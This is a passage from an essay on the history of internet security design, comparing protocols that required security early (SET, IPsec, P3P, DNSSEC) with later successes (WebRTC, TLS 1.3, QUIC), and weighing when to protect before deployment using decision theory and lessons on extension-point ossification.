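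Netscape could easily have blocked insecure scripts on secure pages from the start. JavaScript first appeared in Navigator in late 1995, when few sites used HTTPS, so the rule would not have broken anything important. Netscape did not need to predict a new threat, because HTTPS had been built to stop the kind of attacker who could alter those scripts. Images are a harder case because encryption put a heavy load on 1990s servers, and a shop that had to encrypt every product photo might have left its checkout page on HTTP.

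## Designs that put security first, 1995 to 2021

Cookies, frames, cross-site requests and HTTPS all spread widely, so their history shows the problems with adding security late. It does not show the drawbacks of precaution, because a feature that asks too much of its first users may never attract enough of them to be noticed. Those drawbacks are easier to see in designs that required security early. Four of these failed or stalled: the SET payment protocol, compulsory encryption in IPv6, P3P privacy policies and signed domain names. Several later ones did well.

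### SET and the problem of who pays

Early online shops protected card payments with SSL, the encryption layer behind HTTPS, which the IETF later renamed TLS. SSL protects a card number on its way to the shop, but not from the shop. Paulson, in *SET Cardholder Registration*, describes pornography sites that charged more than the advertised price, expecting customers to be too embarrassed to complain. He also mentions the theft of a million card numbers from sites whose managers had not installed free patches. Shops also risked fraud, because they could not tell whether a customer was using a stolen card.

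Visa and MasterCard released SET (Secure Electronic Transaction) in 1997 to solve both problems. A purchase worked roughly like this:

1. The customer's computer, running a program called a digital wallet, splits the purchase into an order and a payment instruction. It encrypts the order for the shop and the payment instruction for the shop's bank, then signs both.
2. The shop reads the order and forwards the payment instruction, which it cannot open.
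3. The shop's bank decrypts the instruction and asks the customer's bank to approve the payment.
4. The shop receives the approval and confirms the sale, without ever seeing the card number.

Before buying anything, the customer had to install the wallet, create a pair of cryptographic keys and register with a certificate authority, which checked the details with the customer's bank. Registration alone took six messages. Paulson counted 15 subprotocols in SET, and his collaborators spent many hours working through 1,000 pages of documentation. Shops and banks also needed special software. SSL was already in the browser and required no setup by the customer. It also worked in an internet café, where a SET customer would have had no wallet.

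The customer got little in return, since the law in most countries already protected cardholders from fraud. Shops had the most to lose. Jarupunphol and Mitchell explain in *The Future of SET* that card companies treated an SSL sale as "card not present", so the shop had to refund a disputed payment, but treated a SET sale like one made in person. A shop could benefit only if its customers had registered. In the mailing-list discussion *Is cryptography where security took the wrong branch?*, one participant recalls that shops were also supposed to qualify for the lower fees charged on in-person sales, but only "eventually".

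Each group waited for another to move first. David, in *Get ready, SET, wait*, reported that three of Australia's four big banks would not support SET until consumers asked for it, while merchants said that consumers would not ask until the banks supported it. SSL was already in wide use when Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* described Chase Manhattan's plan for a second trial with a thousand customers and up to a dozen merchants. The organisation that ran SET reported that its users had grown by more than 300% since 1998, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting number. Jarupunphol and Mitchell were too optimistic in taking the growth as a sign that SET was still alive.

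Paulson's team proved that registration in SET kept the customer's secrets safe under certain assumptions, but Paulson noticed two weaknesses. A customer could register an old key that someone had already stolen, and a criminal working at a certificate authority could give every cardholder the same supposedly secret number. Fixing the second meant changing one formula in a protocol that Visa and MasterCard had already published. He also found that SET encrypted items that did not need it, such as public keys, which made the protocol harder to check.

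The fraud that SET was meant to prevent did arrive. In Britain, fraud on payments made without the card present grew by 118% between 2003 and 2008, partly because new chip cards had made fraud in shops harder. By then Visa and MasterCard were promoting a simpler scheme, 3-D Secure, which asks the customer for a password during the purchase. Murdoch and Anderson judged it badly designed in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*. The bank's password form appeared in a frame with no address bar, so customers could not see who was asking for the password. When one customer called his bank about the form, the bank told him that its own contractor's address was a phishing site.

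Yet Visa's version of 3-D Secure alone had 250 million users by 2010. Shops that adopted the scheme became less liable for disputed payments, and customers did not need to install anything. Banks could pass liability to customers through the terms and conditions. Murdoch and Anderson concluded that 3-D Secure had the wrong technology but the right incentives, at least for shops and banks. SET had given customers better privacy by hiding their purchases from the bank, but few customers knew or cared enough to register for it.

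### Compulsory IPsec in IPv6

IPv6 was designed in the mid-1990s to replace IPv4, the internet addressing system that was running out of addresses. Its designers also used it to spread IPsec, which encrypts or authenticates individual packets of data regardless of which program sent them. Every device that supported IPv6 had to include IPsec, but using it was optional.

Two devices can use IPsec only if they have agreed on keys. The old IPv6 rules required IPsec but only recommended IKE, the protocol for agreeing on keys automatically. An administrator could enter keys by hand, but that is impractical for more than a few machines. Developers who wanted encryption could put TLS in their own programs without waiting for anyone's operating system or network administrator. IPsec was also available for IPv4, so requiring it in IPv6 gave nobody a reason to switch.

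In *IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 6434), Jankiewicz et al. (2011) reduced the IPsec requirement to a recommendation. They argued that no single security technology suited every need and that IPsec was unlikely to displace the others. A device with one simple purpose might be better served by security built into its application, and a small sensor might lack the computing power for IPsec. A device that did include IPsec now had to support automatic key management.

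Many IPv6 devices had by then shipped without IPsec for years, so the change partly acknowledged what manufacturers were already doing. Beckman (2015) argued on a network operators' mailing list that the vast majority of IPv6 devices did include it. Even if he was right, devices that included IPsec did not necessarily use it. The requirement probably did little harm, since IPv6's inability to communicate directly with IPv4 was a much larger obstacle to adoption. It also seems to have protected few people, because requiring manufacturers to include IPsec did not give strangers a reason to use it between their computers.

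### P3P and policies that nobody checked

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was W3C's attempt to meet a real need by letting browsers read privacy policies for users. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) cites an estimate that a person would spend 244 hours a year reading the policy of every site she visited, even if she read each policy only once a year. Cranor helped develop P3P and later built tools for it.

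W3C started formal work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and published the standard in 2002. The original plan had browsers negotiate with sites over privacy, but W3C dropped this because it was complicated and companies were not interested. In the final version, a site described its practices in a file, using a fixed vocabulary of 17 categories of data, 12 purposes and six types of recipient. It could also send its cookies with a compact policy, a string of short codes summarising how it used the cookies.

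Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to adopt P3P. Starting with version 6 in 2001, Internet Explorer by default blocked third-party cookies that came without a compact policy, or whose policy described practices Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. Advertising networks adopted P3P quickly, as did about a third of the most popular websites, but few other sites did.

But Internet Explorer checked policies only for a list of bad code combinations, so it accepted cookies from sites whose policies were nonsense. Amazon sent the single invented code "AMZN", and Facebook at one point sent "HONK". Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them. About 98% of the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked under the default settings. Thousands of sites had copied the same faulty policies, which Cranor's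 group traced to several blog posts and a page on Microsoft's support site.

Some errors were honest mistakes, such as swapped letters. Companies also complained, fairly, that a compact policy could not show which data was used for which purpose. A site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private would appear to share both. But many sites were plainly avoiding the block. The US Federal Trade Commission could have treated a false policy as deception, but Cranor knew of no public enforcement action based on P3P as of June 2012. W3C had closed the working group in 2006 because companies had stopped participating, and Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported the standard.

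Unlike SET, P3P had an influential browser behind it and a penalty for sites that ignored it. P3P still failed because no browser could tell whether a site's policy was true.

### DNSSEC and the fear of breaking a domain

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names such as shop.example into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its designers in the 1980s gave users no way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker can send them to the wrong server by forging one. The IETF published its first remedy, DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), in January 1997. The attack was known in theory, and the first famous case came that July, when Eugene Kashpureff diverted visitors from the main domain registration site to his own.

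DNSSEC works through a chain of signatures:

1. The operator of shop.example creates a key and signs the domain's records with it.
2. The operator passes a fingerprint of the key to the registry that runs .example, usually through the company that sold the domain. The registry publishes the fingerprint and signs it.
3. The operators of the root, the top of the whole system, vouch for the registry's key in the same way.
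4. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, follows the signatures down from the root and rejects any answer that does not match.

The IETF revised DNSSEC in 2005, but operators did not sign the DNS root until 2010, according to Verisign. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky had demonstrated the threat by showing how quickly an attacker could plant forged answers. Software makers responded with an easy fix that made answers much harder to forge, which made deploying DNSSEC somewhat less urgent.

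DNSSEC adoption has been uneven. APNIC Labs found that professional operators had signed about 92% of top-level zones, such as .com and .se, but Verisign's figures showed that domain owners had signed only 4.3% of the names within .com. According to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), validation reached 36% in 2025 and secure delegation, the share of domains with a complete chain, reached 7%. CircleID points out that people often quote the validation figure when they should quote the delegation figure, because validation depends mainly on which resolver an internet provider uses, while delegation reflects what domain owners chose.

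Owners had reason to hesitate. If a key and its fingerprint stop matching, validating resolvers treat the domain as forged and their users cannot reach it. Correcting the mistake does not end the outage at once, because resolvers store the old fingerprint for a while. The owner takes this risk mainly to protect visitors, and HTTPS already protects them in many cases because an impostor's server normally cannot present a valid certificate for the site.

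Automation may help, as it did with certificates. Some national registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, now collect new fingerprints automatically if the old key has signed the request. New IETF guidelines, RFC 10026, advise registries to reject updates that would break the domain and to let resolvers store a changed fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes at first. But .com, which holds 42% of the world's domains, cannot use the system until ICANN, the body that oversees such registries, approves it. There is also a new penalty for mistakes, which only domains that use DNSSEC face. Realtime Register, a domain registrar, warned customers that from 3 March 2026 the certificate authority DigiCert would refuse a certificate if it found DNSSEC errors.

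### What eight case studies can show

These failures seem to support Thaler and Aboba's conclusion in RFC 5218, based on eight case studies, that security has little effect on a protocol's early success. They call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and "wildly successful" if it far exceeds those goals in purpose or scale. HTTP exceeded its goals in both, and people now use it for much more than fetching web pages.

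RFC 5218, "What Makes for a Successful Protocol?", lists protection against threats only among the factors for wild success, along with extensibility and the ability to grow. Open code and specifications help a protocol from the start, though less than filling a real need does.

Thaler and Aboba's ratings clearly support part of this, that a protocol can succeed early without good security. HTTP, IPv4, SSH, the wifi encryption scheme WEP and the login protocol RADIUS all spread despite protection they judged inadequate. Among the successes, they rated only the protection of network address translation, which lets several devices share one internet address, as adequate.

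Thaler and Aboba's eight cases cannot show whether strong security affects early success, because neither of the two failures was rated as well protected. They rated protection as inadequate for multicast between networks and as unknown for WAP, an early system for browsing on phones. They also chose the cases themselves, and describe their selection as "sufficient to justify the conclusions". RADIUS did beat TACACS+, which had better encryption, but they attribute this to RADIUS's open specifications and code.

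WEP further complicates the argument because people adopted it for security on wireless networks, where they had no alternative, though it turned out to be badly flawed. SET and DNSSEC are useful additions to the sample because they offered real protection and still stalled. But in both cases the people who had to do the work gained too little from it, so these cases do not show that security itself put anyone off.

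### WebRTC and features that require HTTPS

Browser makers later found ways to require security without much effort from users. WebRTC lets people make voice and video calls from a web page without a plug-in. Google released its WebRTC code in 2011, and the IETF and W3C completed the main standards in January 2021. WebRTC requires encryption, which websites cannot turn off.

The IETF also considered a simpler method in which two browsers would exchange encryption keys through the website's server. It would have worked better with existing phone equipment, but it would have let the site's operator record the keys and decrypt calls. The working group prohibited the method even though Chrome already supported it. Companies that wanted to connect browsers to older phones had to run gateways that translated between the two.

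WebRTC also includes a consent check similar to the CORS preflight. Before a browser sends sound or video to an address, it sends a short test message and waits for a valid reply. Without this check, a popular hostile page could make its visitors' browsers flood a victim with video. The designers were less successful with privacy. To connect two people directly, a browser must find its own network addresses, and a demonstration in 2015 showed how a page could read them, sometimes revealing the real location of someone using a VPN. Browser makers later began to hide some of the addresses.

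Secure contexts apply the same idea to features in general. The browser offers a feature only to pages that arrived over HTTPS. Chrome has applied this rule to service workers since it introduced them in January 2015. A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle later requests, so that the site can work offline. Without the rule, an attacker in a café could have installed one through an unencrypted page and kept control of the user's visits to that site after the user went home. Browsers make an exception for pages on the developer's own computer, so that developers can test without a certificate.

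Geolocation, which tells a site where the user is, was at first available to sites without HTTPS. When Chrome began requiring HTTPS for it in April 2016, existing sites had to change. In 2018 Mozilla decided to require HTTPS for nearly all new features in Firefox. Requiring HTTPS for a new feature breaks no existing page and gives developers who want the feature an immediate reason to get a certificate.

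### HTTP/2, TLS 1.3 and QUIC

HTTP/2, which the IETF published in May 2015, lets a browser fetch many files at once over a single connection. The working group could not agree to require encryption, so the standard allows both encrypted and unencrypted use. Google and Mozilla chose to support only encrypted HTTP/2 in their browsers, as did other browser makers. Site owners therefore needed HTTPS to get HTTP/2's faster page loads. Browser makers also had a practical reason to require encryption, because some equipment between browser and server mishandles unfamiliar traffic that it can read.

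The group based HTTP/2 on SPDY, an earlier Google protocol that compressed cookies together with text an attacker could influence. In 2012 two researchers showed that the compressed size could reveal the cookie, so the group gave HTTP/2 a compression method designed to resist this attack. HTTP/2 was still open to attacks that encryption does not prevent. In 2023 attackers found they could overwhelm servers by rapidly opening and canceling requests, and Google reported one attack of 398 million requests a second.

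TLS 1.3, published in August 2018, changed more than any earlier version of TLS. Researchers had repeatedly broken parts of earlier versions, usually through old options that servers still accepted, so the working group removed those options. It also invited researchers to analyze the draft mathematically. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modeled the protocol with a program called Tamarin and found that a proposed way for users to prove their identity partway through a connection would let an attacker impersonate them. The group fixed the flaw before publishing the standard. Paulson had used similar methods on SET, but only after its publication.

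Some firewalls and filtering devices in companies and schools dropped TLS 1.3 connections because the opening messages did not look like those of earlier versions. Google had to turn off the draft version for Chrome users in early 2017 after such failures. The older standard had always allowed for new versions, but its extension points had gone unused for so long that many devices handled them wrongly. The working group eventually disguised a TLS 1.3 connection as a resumed TLS 1.2 one, with an old version number and a dummy message. Working around the problem added about a year.

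In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the working group to keep an older key exchange in TLS 1.3 that let companies decrypt their own traffic for monitoring. The working group refused, because the same method would let anyone who later stole a server's key decrypt recorded conversations. It did make one concession to speed. TLS 1.3 lets a returning visitor send data without waiting for the server to respond, although an attacker might be able to replay that data. Servers can decline this option.

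QUIC, published in May 2021, builds TLS 1.3 into the transport layer, which handles lost data and controls speed. It sets up connections faster, and one lost packet no longer holds up every file. It encrypts most of the information that network equipment used to read, so the equipment cannot come to depend on that information as it did with TLS. Network operators objected that they would lose a way to diagnose problems, and the working group let browsers and servers reveal a single bit that helps operators estimate delays.

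Google could try QUIC without asking anyone else because it controlled both Chrome and many popular servers. If a network blocks QUIC, the browser uses an older protocol. Users and site owners could therefore adopt QUIC gradually without any page failing, which was not possible with SET.

### Rules that made precaution routine

The IETF has required a security section in every RFC since 1993, but these sections were often weak at first. Rescorla and Korver's guidelines, RFC 3552, required authors to cover specific attacks, including eavesdropping, replayed messages and denial of service, and to state which ones the protocol does not resist. An unsafe design can still comply if the RFC explains its weaknesses.

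RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014), followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. It classifies such surveillance as a technical attack, whatever the motive, and says that IETF designers should reduce it where possible. Working groups must be able to explain how they considered it, but their documents don't need a separate section on it. W3C's questionnaire on security and privacy, first drafted by West in 2015, is more specific. Authors must consider what information a feature exposes, whether that is the minimum necessary, and how the feature behaves in third-party content. Considering the last question for cookies in 1994 might have revealed that adverts embedded in other sites could use them to track people.

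It is hard to tell how much effect these rules had. RFC 7258 probably strengthened the case for encryption in QUIC, but Google had already built encryption into its version. The people most likely to follow the rules had often written them. A questionnaire can prompt a team to think about a threat, but browser makers may still disagree on the remedy.

### Why some designs spread and others stalled

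| Design | Who did the work | What they gained | Who had to agree | Threat already demonstrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Customers, shops, banks | Less fraud for shops, little for customers | All of them | Yes, in card payments elsewhere |
| IPsec in IPv6 | Device makers, administrators | Little | Makers, and both ends of each connection | Yes, on IPv4 |
| P3P | Websites | Cookies that Internet Explorer accepted | Browser makers and websites | Not in 1997, but by 2000 |
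| DNSSEC | Domain owners, DNS operators | Little, with a risk of outages | Owners, registries, resolver operators | Yes, from 1997 |
| WebRTC | Browser makers | Calls without a plug-in | A few browser makers | Yes, in phone calls elsewhere |
| HTTP/2 over TLS | Site owners | Faster pages | A few browser makers, then each site | Yes |
| Secure contexts | Site owners | New features | A few browser makers, then each site | Yes, for altered pages |
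| TLS 1.3 | Makers of browsers and servers | Faster connections | Each browser and server, plus equipment between them | Yes, on older versions |
| QUIC | Google, then others | Faster connections | Google alone at first | Yes, on older protocols |

Whether a threat had been demonstrated explains little of the difference between the designs that succeeded and those that failed. A famous attack and Kaminsky's demonstration both supported the case for DNSSEC, yet most domain owners still ignored it. Incentives and the number of parties involved explain more. In every successful case, the people who had to act got something they wanted besides security, and a few companies could start without waiting for the rest. P3P also met much of this description, but a browser cannot check whether a privacy policy is honest, though it can check whether a connection is encrypted.

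Timing is another possible explanation. The failed designs date from the 1990s, when computers were slower, certificates were expensive and users installed new browsers by hand. By 2015 browsers updated themselves and HTTPS was spreading quickly. Jarupunphol and Mitchell suggested in *Failures of SET Implementation* that a wallet built into every browser might have given SET a better chance. All of the successes came later, so comparing the nine designs cannot separate the effect of better incentives from that of better conditions.

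### Which successes answered speculative threats

The successful designs added protection before release, but much of what they prevented was already happening, and their designers knew the threats from earlier versions. People had eavesdropped on unencrypted web traffic long before HTTP/2, and TLS 1.3 removed options that researchers had already broken. QUIC hid information partly because equipment makers had just shown how they would use it.

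WebRTC and service workers are better examples. Tapped WebRTC calls and hostile service workers were speculative threats because neither feature existed yet, but the designers reasoned from close precedents in tapped phones and altered web pages. The designers also knew how to respond, because encryption already worked and browser makers could require it before any site depended on unencrypted connections.

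The testing of TLS 1.3 comes closest to precaution against a threat that nobody had named. When Cremers and colleagues began modelling the draft, they set out what the protocol was supposed to guarantee and searched for any way to violate it, without looking for the impersonation attack in particular. This method works only for properties that someone can state precisely, and it would not have revealed the problem with firewalls.

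## How to decide whether to protect before deployment

Cookies and frames became hard to fix once sites depended on them, while SET and DNSSEC required so much work up front that few people adopted them. A standards body that knows this still has to work out which mistake it is closer to making. The usual arguments for protecting early and for waiting both depend on assumptions that hold only in some cases.

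### The premises behind shipping first

1. A protocol that nobody uses protects nobody.
2. Security requirements put off early users and developers.
3. Designers who try to foresee attacks often prepare for the wrong ones.
4. If a real attack appears, there will be time to add a protection.

An unused protocol neither protects nor exposes anyone, so the loss from its failure depends on what people use instead. Most shoppers who never registered for SET paid over SSL, which left their card numbers with the shop. If SSL had been as safe as SET, SET's failure would have mattered to Visa and MasterCard but hardly at all to customers.

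The second premise holds mainly when users or developers have to do the work, as with SET, and not when browser makers do it for them, as with WebRTC.

Platform makers still have strong reasons to hurry. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes three features of software markets: a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching is costly for users. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early is very valuable. Anderson therefore considers it perfectly rational in many of them to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform also has to attract developers, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely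 irrelevant.

Buyers do little to correct this, because they cannot judge how secure a product is. Anderson compares them to used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad. They offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at it, and only bad cars remain for sale. Anderson explains why firms ship first, but he does not show that their users benefit.

The claim that designers prepare for the wrong attacks covers two errors. They may fear an attack that never comes, or foresee a real attack and choose a defence that does not work. The second error is more common in the web's history. W3C foresaw online tracking and produced P3P, whose policies no browser could verify. The designers of CORS foresaw forged requests but overlooked how much control scripts would have over headers. This history is a poor guide to how common false alarms are, though, because people tend to forget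 them.

Anderson argues that defenders should expect gaps in any defence because different testers find different flaws in a large program, so an attacker with little time can find one that a well-funded defender has missed. The defender does better with a measure that removes a whole class of flaws, such as a compiler that prevents one common memory error. Requiring HTTPS for new browser features similarly blocks every attack that depends on altering the page in transit, including attacks nobody has thought of.

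The premise that problems can be fixed later is the least reliable of the four. Browser makers eventually fixed insecure images on secure pages, but Google gave up on removing third-party cookies, and any site can still frame a page whose owner has not opted out.

### The premises behind protecting early

1. Designers can change a technology easily only while they know little about its harms.
2. When a choice is irreversible and more information is on the way, it pays to keep options open.
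3. Early choices can become permanent even if they are poor ones.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the first of these as a dilemma in 1980. While people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the dilemma arises because a technology's effects emerge only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their lives.

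Early control is easy but poorly informed, so the Collingridge dilemma does not on its own favour precaution. Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies that people could correct. He preferred decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong, and systems of many small units over a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. He counted nuclear power and the American space shuttle among the inflexible technologies. He also thought that competition made correction harder, because rivals race to improve the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

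Critics object that Collingridge drew too sharp a line between early and late. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions his assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and notes that he criticised the dilemma himself. The history of cookies supports the objection, because the IETF's group had described the tracking threat by early 1996, when hardly any business yet depended on tracking.

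### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible choices call for extra caution. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the intergovernmental organisation's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government can either clear for farming or preserve. Once cleared, the forest is gone. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

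- Clearing it now earns 60 in this period and 60 in the next, or 120 in total.
- Committing now to preserve it for good earns 20 in this period. In the next it earns 160 if its plants prove medically valuable and 20 if they do not. With equal chances, the expected total is 20 + 80 + 10 = 110.
- Preserving it for now and deciding later also earns 20 in this period. If the plants prove valuable, the government keeps the forest and gains 160. If not, it clears the forest and gains 60. The expected total is 20 + 80 + 30 = 130.

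If the government compares only the two permanent commitments, it will clear the forest. Waiting is worth 10 more than clearing, and this difference is the quasi-option value. The difference exists only because the government will learn something while it waits, so delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) quotes their view that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. In Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), people's choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will commit less today. However, the theory is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions and does not hold generally when the choice is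 a matter of degree.

Protocol designers usually cannot take back a permissive default. Browser makers can relax a strict rule without breaking any page, but tightening a loose one breaks whatever relied on it. This is a good argument for starting strict, with some qualifications.

Strictness can also do permanent damage, because developers who choose a rival protocol may never return. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where a government that delays action avoids spending money it cannot recover but allows warming it cannot reverse.

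The other concerns how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development can reveal the facts. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site holds oil. They think this is uncommon in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. Protocols fall in between. Cremers and colleagues found a flaw in TLS 1.3 by modelling a draft, but Google had to turn the draft on for Chrome users to learn how many firewalls would drop its connections. Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the information. If a small trial is enough, designers can learn most of what they need before anyone depends on the protocol.

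### Path dependence and the keyboard dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an early choice that persisted after the reasons for it were gone. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, which gave offices a reason to keep buying them. David argued that this kept a better layout, patented by August Dvorak in the 1930s, from replacing it.

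Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in 1989. In his model, two technologies compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Some prefer one technology and some the other, but each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If, by chance, enough people who favour one arrive in a row, its lead grows so large that even people who would otherwise prefer the other choose it. Small early accidents can therefore decide the outcome, and the winner may not be the better technology.

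The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the keyboard story was largely a myth. The best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a wartime US Navy study that they thought was badly controlled and that Dvorak seemed to have had a part in. A 1956 government study found that retraining typists was not worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that a result people regret in hindsight is a failure worth correcting only if someone could have known of a better option at the time and reached it at an acceptable cost. If switching would bring a large gain, some firm should also have a reason to organise the switch.

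By this test, Netscape's decision to leave third-party cookies on became a mistake only in 1996, when a remedy became available to it. The argument about private incentives works less well for security. The firm that could organise the switch may gain little from it, as happened with third-party cookies in Chrome, while the people who would benefit are too scattered to pay for it.

### A rule for a single threat

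A designer can turn these arguments into a rough calculation by estimating eight quantities:

- p, the chance that the threat becomes real
- q, the chance that a measure chosen now would stop it
- C, the cost of building that measure
- D, the value of the adoption lost because of it
- H, the harm done before anyone repairs the protocol
- R, the cost of the retrofit
- s, the chance that the retrofit succeeds
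- L, the lasting harm if it does not

If the threat becomes real and the protocol has no protection, the loss is K = H + R + (1 − s)L. A group that waits therefore expects to lose p × K. A group that protects early pays C + D whatever happens, and it still expects to lose p × (1 − q) × K because its measure may not fit the attack. Early protection is cheaper when C + D + p(1 − q)K is less than pK, which simplifies to:

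**Protect early if p × q × K is greater than C + D.**

Suppose that p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, and that C is 2, D is 5, H is 20, R is 10 and L is 60, measured in the same unit. The table compares waiting and early protection with a third choice, which is to ship without the protection but spend 1 unit on a reserved extension point, a place in the protocol where designers can add a protection later. If the extension point works, it raises s to 0.8.

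| Expected total cost | Retrofit succeeds half the time (s = 0.5) | Retrofit succeeds one time in five (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| K, the loss if the threat becomes real | 60 | 78 |
| Wait | 12 | 15.6 |
| Protect early | 13 | 14.8 |
| Reserve an extension point that works | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Reserve an extension point that fails | 13 | 16.6 |

With s at 0.5, p × q × K is 6, less than the 7 that protection costs, so waiting is slightly better. With s at 0.2, it is 7.8, so early protection is slightly better. The decision changes when s is one third. The threat is equally likely in both columns, so a group that spends all its time arguing about whether an attack will happen may be neglecting whether the group could still change the protocol afterwards, which matters just as much.

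The reserved extension point does best because it takes little to add and helps whenever the attack comes, even if the designers would have guessed the wrong defence. If it works, early protection is no longer worthwhile in this example, because K falls to 42 and p × q × K to 4.2. It does not have to be very reliable. If s would be 0.2 without it, reserving it beats waiting if it has at least a 14% chance of working, and beats early protection if that chance is a little over 25%.

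The quantities also change, so the answer can be different a year later. For a block on third-party cookies, D was small in early 1996 and large by 1997. Blocking insecure scripts on secure pages was a simpler case in 1995, because p and q were both close to 1 and D was close to 0.

### Why unused extension points stop working

The table's most attractive option depends on an extension point still working years after the designers reserved it, and often it no longer does. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), conclude that unused mechanisms fail most often. Engineers call the result ossification, meaning that the specification still allows the protocol to change but the installed software no longer does.

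A programmer may write code that accepts only the values in use at the time, and nobody notices because no other values arrive. When a new value appears, the software crashes, drops the connection or returns an error. The designers of the new value have to find each faulty product, persuade its maker to fix it and wait for customers to install the fix. A company that adopts the new value early looks less reliable than its competitors, so few companies want to go first.

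The old method for choosing a TLS version and the extension that lets a browser tell a server which site it wants were both sound as specified. The first failed when TLS 1.3 arrived. The second allowed for several types of name, but the IETF only ever standardised one, the domain name, and software makers handled the rest so inconsistently that the TLS community has given up on adding another type. Even a low failure rate can prevent deployment. Very few network paths rejected TCP Fast Open, a method of speeding up new connections, but its designers could not deploy it because it needed nearly all paths to accept it.

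Heavily used extension points have fared much better. Email programs constantly receive unfamiliar header lines and must process headers to deliver any mail, so a program that could not handle them would fail immediately. Thomson and Pauly recommend building protocols this way, with a few extension points that ordinary operation depends on instead of many specialised ones. They also give an example of a mechanism that worked despite a lack of earlier use. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required devices to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number. Older devices did so when later versions appeared, probably because the instruction was so simple.

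Where real use is too rare, software makers can imitate it by greasing the extension point. In TLS it works as follows:

1. The IETF reserves a set of values and guarantees that they will never have a meaning.
2. A browser opens a connection by sending the server a list of the options it supports, and adds one of the reserved values at random.
3. A correctly written server ignores the unfamiliar value and chooses a real option.
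4. A faulty server fails, and its maker finds the fault while there is still time to fix it.

The values are random so that a lazy programmer finds it easier to handle unknown values properly than to filter out the reserved ones. Greasing has exposed faults in TLS, but Thomson and Pauly think its wider effectiveness is unproven. It tests only whether software tolerates a new value, which is a small part of supporting a new feature, and some kinds of extension point cannot be greased. Greasing also requires enough participants to accept that some connections will fail.

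An extension point that has become unusable can still be repaired, but the repair can be difficult and disruptive. Some DNS servers mishandled the extension mechanism EDNS, so resolver makers added a workaround that switched it off for those servers. In 2019 the makers agreed to remove the workaround on the same day. This took an enormous amount of coordination, and a small number of domains became unreachable for most users.

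### Extensions that carry security

Older software may also ignore a protection added later through an extension point. Software should normally ignore extensions it does not understand, so that old and new versions can work together. *Design Considerations for Protocol Extensions* (RFC 6709; Carpenter, Aboba and Cheshire, 2012) warns that this may be unsafe when the extension carries a security instruction. In RADIUS, for example, a login server can send network equipment a filter that limits what a user may reach. Equipment that does not recognise the filter may ignore it and let the user in without any limits, and the server may receive no sign that this happened.

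The alternative is to mark the extension as mandatory, so that software that doesn't understand it must refuse and return an error. Carpenter and colleagues advise listing the unsupported extensions in the error, so that the sender can try again without them. But a mandatory extension cuts off old software, which brings back the loss of adoption that the designers hoped to avoid by waiting. And if the sender retries without the protection, an attacker who can cause errors may be able to remove it. Something similar happened in TLS, where some servers, including those of online banks, refused connections that contained unfamiliar extensions or version numbers. Browsers began retrying with older settings, which weakened the defence against attackers who force a connection down to an older version.

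Carpenter and colleagues also advise designers to limit extension points to needs they can reasonably anticipate, state what software must do with an unknown value, and include examples that developers can test. Without examples, faults may go unnoticed until the protocol is in wide use. Each later extension needs a security analysis as thorough as the original protocol's, because it may undermine an existing protection, as happened when Hardy's compiler gained a new permission.

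### Planning to replace a protocol

Replacing a protocol is sometimes easier than keeping an extension point usable. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017) asks designers to compare the two, because reserving a field without a clear idea of its use has caused problems, for example with a "security" field in the original SNMP.

Thaler recommends that a plan for moving to a new protocol or version should cover:

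- what people have already deployed, including versions that depart from the standard
- what each party would gain or lose by changing
- the phases of the change, with a condition for moving from one to the next
- how to measure progress
- what to do if the change fails
- how to reach people who do not follow the IETF

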